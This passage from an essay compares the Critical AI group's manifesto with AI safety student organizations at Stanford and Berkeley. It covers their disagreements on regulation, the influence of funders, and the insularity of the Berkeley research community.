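Critical AI argues that companies and effective altruist donors have too much influence over the debate and steer it toward speculative dangers. It wants more attention to surveillance, military uses of AI, the environmental effects of data centers, harm to children and the largely unseen workers who help produce AI systems. Its criticism is close to Gebru's, but Critical AI also has a local organization and a research program. Its working groups study the economics of AI, pricing based on customer surveillance, the manifestos of technology leaders,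 and regulation.

The disagreement with AI safety groups is partly about policy. Critical AI says it is not calling for a ban or a moratorium, while Coxon wants governments to slow AI development. But both want binding rules for companies, and a student could reasonably work on surveillance as well as the loss of human control.

The manifesto's weakest claim is that the most important harms are "strategically buried". It names funders with an interest in the debate but offers no evidence that they hid particular harms. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation, but it does not refute the case for normal regulation. Aviation regulators investigate accidents and can ground aircraft, and governments could treat AI incidents similarly.

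A group with a manifesto can also pressure its members toward a conclusion. Critical AI invites disagreement and says it will keep revising its manifesto, much as AI safety organizers say they welcome skeptics. An easy test of both groups would be to have each lead one of the other's discussions.

### Whether the criticism applies to Berkeley

The Post mentioned Berkeley only when Mukobi said that Stanford lagged behind it, so the article is not evidence of how BASIS recruited. The criticisms of Mukobi's plan and of SAIA's book giveaways do not apply to BASIS, but Gebru's argument does, because BASIS also introduces students to catastrophic risk and asks some of them to plan careers around it.

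Edwards's complaint that the field cuts out academia applies less to Berkeley. BASIS's faculty advisor, Stuart Russell, founded the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a few of the group's first project supervisors were at UC Berkeley, though most came from elsewhere. Students therefore still did much of their research outside the university's labs.

Insularity may be a bigger problem at Berkeley than at Stanford. Transformer describes Berkeley and San Francisco as two of the few cities where the field's funders and researchers live and work close together, often sharing offices with friends and partners. That makes it easy for a Berkeley student to find a mentor, but also to spend several years hearing mostly from people who know one another.
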